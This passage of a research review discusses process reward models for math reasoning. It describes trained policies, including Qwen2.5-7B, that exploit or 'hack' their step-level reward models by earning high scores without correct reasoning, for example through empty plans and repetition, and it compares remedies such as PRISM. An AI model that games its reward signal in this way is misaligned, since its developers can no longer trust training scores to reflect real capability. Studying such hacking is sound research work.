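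The advantage did not hold for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which eventually hacked both PRMs. Gadetsky and colleagues have not established why their PRM lasts longer. Human labels cannot fully explain the early failure, because the PRM that Cheng and colleagues used was also trained on PRM800K and lasted until step 270 with the same policy and rule.

Accepting fewer wrong steps may also help. Agrawal and colleagues trained a 1.5B policy with PRISM as the reward, and it reached 42.5% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 31.2% with the original Qwen PRM. The difference on MATH was only 1.6 points, PRISM's policy did slightly worse on the olympiad problems, and neither policy solved any AIME problem.

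Cheng and colleagues note that DeepSeek's report on R1, its reasoning model, lists PRMs among the approaches that did not work. They also cite the report on the danger that a policy will exploit rewards produced by a neural network. The hacking in all of these studies supports that concern. The remedies were tested on policies of at most 7 billion parameters, so the results don't settle whether a PRM would be worth using to train a much larger model.

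### Whether "fluency detector" is the right name

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs work as "fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers". Their own test with changed numbers is the best evidence against calling them fluency detectors. The test leaves every word unchanged, so the solution is just as fluent, yet the Qwen PRM's score falls by 0.85. Noticing that a 3 should be an 8 doesn't require deep understanding, but it does require more than judging style. The same PRM also locates more than half of the first errors in ProcessBench, where language models wrote all the solutions and the wrong steps usually read as smoothly as the right ones.

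The empty opening sentence is also weak evidence that PRMs reward plausible wording in place of correct reasoning. It contains no error, so a PRM that judges correctness should accept it. The mistake was to train only for the absence of errors.

The PRMs mostly fail to detect whether a step advances the solution. They give high scores to plans that lead nowhere and to needless repetition, as long as nothing in them is visibly false. Tiwari and colleagues similarly attribute the failures to PRMs detecting local features but missing progress and overall validity. The Qwen PRM would therefore be better described as a "local consistency checker" than as a "fluency detector", a name that fits Skywork's 1.5B PRM better because rewording alone removed much of what its policy had gained.
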